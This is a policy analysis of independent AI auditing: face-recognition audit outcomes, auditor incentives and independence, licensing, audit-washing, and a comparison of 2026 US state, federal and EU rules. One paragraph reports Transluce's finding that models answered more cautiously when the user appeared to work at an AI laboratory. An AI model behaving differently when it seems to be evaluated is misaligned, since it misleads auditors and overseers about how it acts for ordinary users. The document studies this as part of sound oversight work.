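The best-known evidence comes from face recognition. In 2017 the Gender Shades researchers ran software from three companies on photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians and recorded how often it got the person's gender wrong. They published the results in 2018 and named the companies. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had left out. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women, the group with the worst results:

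| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate, 2017 | Error rate, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Naming them probably made them improve, but the comparison can't prove it. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as much from a worse start. The named companies also knew what kind of test they had failed, and the second audit used the same photographs, so some of the improvement could be specific to the benchmark.

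The improvements were also uneven. IBM's new version still misclassified about one in six darker-skinned women, close to the rate for Kairos, which had faced no public criticism from the first audit. A lower error rate doesn't settle whether the police, for example, should use such software at all.

Face recognition may be an unusually encouraging case. Birhane and colleagues compared audits by regulators, law firms, civil society groups, journalists, academics and consultants, and found that only some of them led to the accountability the auditors wanted. They connect success to an audit's design, its methods and the institution behind it. Responses to other findings also varied. The manufacturer of the biased health-care software voluntarily worked with its critics on a repair, but Arkansas kept using its home-care algorithm until a court stopped it.

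Famous audits probably led to more change than most audits do, because an audit that a company ignored is less likely to become famous. Researchers would get better evidence by listing audits when they begin and recording what happens afterward, both at the audited companies and at similar companies that nobody audited.

### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

An experiment on pollution audits shows how much the terms of an auditor's job can matter. Industrial plants in Gujarat, India, had to have their emissions audited, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some plants, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck a sample of their readings. Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the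 legal limit when the true figure was above it. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and their plants then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the effect came from the change in payment.

Letting developers choose their auditors can weaken audits even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five firms would detect a particular flaw with probabilities of 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 30%. If a regulator assigned one at random, the chance of detection would be 66%. If the developer picked the firm with a record of the mildest findings, and that was also the firm least likely to detect the flaw, the chance would be 30%.

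Current proposals mostly deal with payment. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets a developer choose and pay its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the results. This removes the crudest incentive, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would also rule out evaluators that do other significant business with the companies. It calls for each company to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them disclose where they disagree. This should make it harder for a developer to get a lenient audit through its choice of auditor, because it would have to find several lenient firms.

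The choice of metrics can matter as much as the choice of auditor, since a company audited against its own standards can keep them lenient. The FRONTIER Act would partly avoid this by having organisations that apply for a verifier's licence propose the benchmarks and metrics. The Department of Commerce would have to find these adequate before granting a licence.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with about as much access as the company's own risk teams. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes two critics. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, agrees that auditors need access to staff, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he expects that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with employees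 will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, calls the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture".

An auditor inside the company may also see different behavior from a model than the public does. According to Krywko, the research laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory. The effects were small on average, and the auditor could easily avoid them by running some tests from ordinary customer accounts.

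Under Amodei's proposal, evaluators could publish their findings, and Anthropic could redact material that was proprietary, legally privileged or sensitive for security, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that any right to redact defeats the purpose. That seems too strong, because a public report on how a model could help build a weapon might itself do harm. But a company that alone decides what counts as proprietary can withhold a lot of evidence without censoring any conclusion, as METR's experience with its November review of Anthropic shows.

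The FRONTIER Act has a sensible remedy for overly broad redactions. Federal officials could read the full report on request, and they or a participating state attorney general could challenge a redaction. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 30 days to rule on the challenge.

### Who audits the auditors?

Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the White House's recent agreement with AI companies calls for outside assessments without defining who is qualified to make them, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the agreement does leave these points undefined.

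Financial auditing had the same problem. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article on the new state laws by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, argues that reputation disciplines accounting firms, citing Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after signing off on the energy company Enron's books. The example supports the opposite conclusion just as well, because the threat to Andersen's reputation didn't prevent the audit failure, and in 2002 Congress created the PCAOB to register and inspect the auditors of listed companies.

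Several American proposals follow that model. According to the Transparency Coalition, California's legislature passed two measures in 2026. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public register and forbids anyone not on it to sell AI audits. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing scheme. The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers federally. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on the number of verifiers and their independence from the industry.

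The bill would also revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection against catastrophe. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction, and that the failure happened because the developer didn't make the correction. This gives verifiers a strong reason to search thoroughly, but also a reason to list every weakness they can think of, much as an investigator agent in a planted-flaw test can make ten guesses when only one has to be right. The department would need to check whether the important findings stood out. It would have to do most of this checking itself, because the bill protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm.

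There are good arguments against licensing auditors now. Licensing costs money, and Desai herself warns that it could price out smaller developers. Expertise is also scarce. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, and people with those skills can earn far more working for the developers. If few people qualify for a licence, the market might be left to two or three firms, and a regulator would then hesitate to punish them.

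Standards could also come too early. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend are still very hard to build, and that there is little agreement on the main risks. If California had fixed a list of approved benchmarks in 2024, developers could have spent two years training models to pass them.

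This last objection is a reason against setting fixed metrics, but a much weaker one against registering auditors. Rules on conflicts of interest, record-keeping and disclosure go out of date slowly because they depend little on how the models work. A regulator could begin with those rules, have a second team repeat a random sample of audits, and let auditors choose their tests but require them to defend the choice. Repeating audits is expensive, but the rechecks in Gujarat covered only a sample of readings, and auditors didn't know which ones.

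### Audit-washing

A company engages in audit-washing when it uses an audit, even an accurate one, to suggest that its system is safer or fairer than the evidence shows. For example, if an auditor checked only how a bank stores its customers' data, the bank would mislead people by advertising its loan model as "independently audited."

Desai considers it a warning sign when the auditor helped design the controls she is now assessing, or when major risks fall outside the audit's scope. Anyone can check for the second by comparing the company's public claim with the scope section of the report. Some of New York's published hiring audits would have failed this check.

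An auditor's overall record can also reveal a problem. Suppose one system in five has a serious fault, and a competent auditor finds 80% of such faults. She would fail 16% of her clients, so the chance that she would pass 40 in a row is 0.84⁴⁰, or about 0.1%. An auditor with a perfect record might still be competent. Perhaps only careful companies hire her, or the clients she failed kept their reports private. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders need to know how many audits she began. Medical researchers register clinical trials before they start for a similar reason. A register of audits could record the claim, scope and criteria of each audit before anyone has seen a result.

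The audit contract and the drafts of the report would be the most direct evidence, because they would show whether the company narrowed the scope after an early finding, or whether a "serious" weakness became a "minor" one in the final report. Outsiders rarely see these documents, so an overseer would need the power to demand them. Illinois also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The state could use this rule against audit-washing, although the rule exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

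### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Outside audit | Criteria | Auditor's access | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law; audits from 2028) | Every year | The Act, including the developer's own safety framework | All materials reasonably necessary; the developer may restrict notes and copying | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Not required | The developer's own framework | None required | Up to $1 million per violation |
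| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Not required | The developer's own framework | None required | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Yes; companies to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | Whether the company's controls work | No detailed terms | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Every year, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | The developer's own framework; for the largest, whether its protections are adequate | Materials, records, staff and systems | Up to $1 million per violation per day; suspension in an emergency |
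| EU AI Act and code of practice (in force) | Usually, for the riskiest models of companies that sign the code | Whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable | Adequate access for evaluators; the European Commission can demand its own | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and report serious incidents. They must also describe how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to use any. New York's law is similar. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's approach on the grounds that companies hold much of the expertise and governments need more evidence before they write detailed rules. That is a fair reason to start with disclosure, but it leaves verification to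 public bodies, which can do little without staff who can test companies' claims.

Illinois adopted much of the California and New York model and added annual audits when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it the first American law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from transparency to verification.

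The audit's scope is fairly narrow. In the engrossed bill, a version from before the governor's signature, the auditor reports whether the developer "substantially complied" with the Act, describes any material deviations and assesses internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, but it doesn't have to follow the auditor's recommendations. A finding can still have consequences, because the state's attorney general can fine a developer for breaking its own framework. However, the developer may weaken the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and next year's auditor will check compliance with the weaker version.

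A $1 million fine is small for a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, equal to about 26 minutes' income. Under the FRONTIER Act, a single violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, and the EU's maximum for the same developer would be $600 million. These are upper limits, and New York City's record on hiring audits shows that fines do little if the agency rarely looks for violations. Publicity may matter more than fines to a company that sells to cautious customers.

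Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure that someone fixes the problems. The forum that receives the findings is therefore inside the company. A board can dismiss a chief executive, which most regulators cannot do, but its members answer to shareholders and need not tell the public what the auditor found. The accord creates no legal requirements, although President Trump called it morally binding.

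In December the companies agreed on dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have held a meeting of the board committee.

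The auditor may therefore arrive a month before there are any standards to audit against. This would do no harm if she helped make them stricter, but she would then be assessing standards she had helped write. No one has set a date for her to finish.

The FRONTIER Act is the only American proposal in the table under which an outsider would judge whether a company's protections are good enough. This review would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. But the bill considers protections acceptable if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier who can't tell whether the chance of a disaster is one in 100 or one in 10,000 can't reliably make that comparison. The comparison also requires a political judgement about how many deaths a benefit is worth.

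The bill went to two House committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed parts of the bill in September, including mandatory outside audits. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* presents it as a national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. If the bill passes, it could replace the Illinois audits before the first one takes place.

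The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. It doesn't require an outsider to do the evaluation. The code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, asks for independent external evaluators as well. A signatory can do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Qualified evaluators are scarce, so the second exception could apply often.

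For most high-risk uses, such as hiring software, the EU AI Act lets the provider check its own compliance. But for general-purpose models, the European Commission can run its own evaluation or appoint independent experts to do it, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission would then choose the auditor, set the questions and receive the answers first. After the evaluation, it can order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
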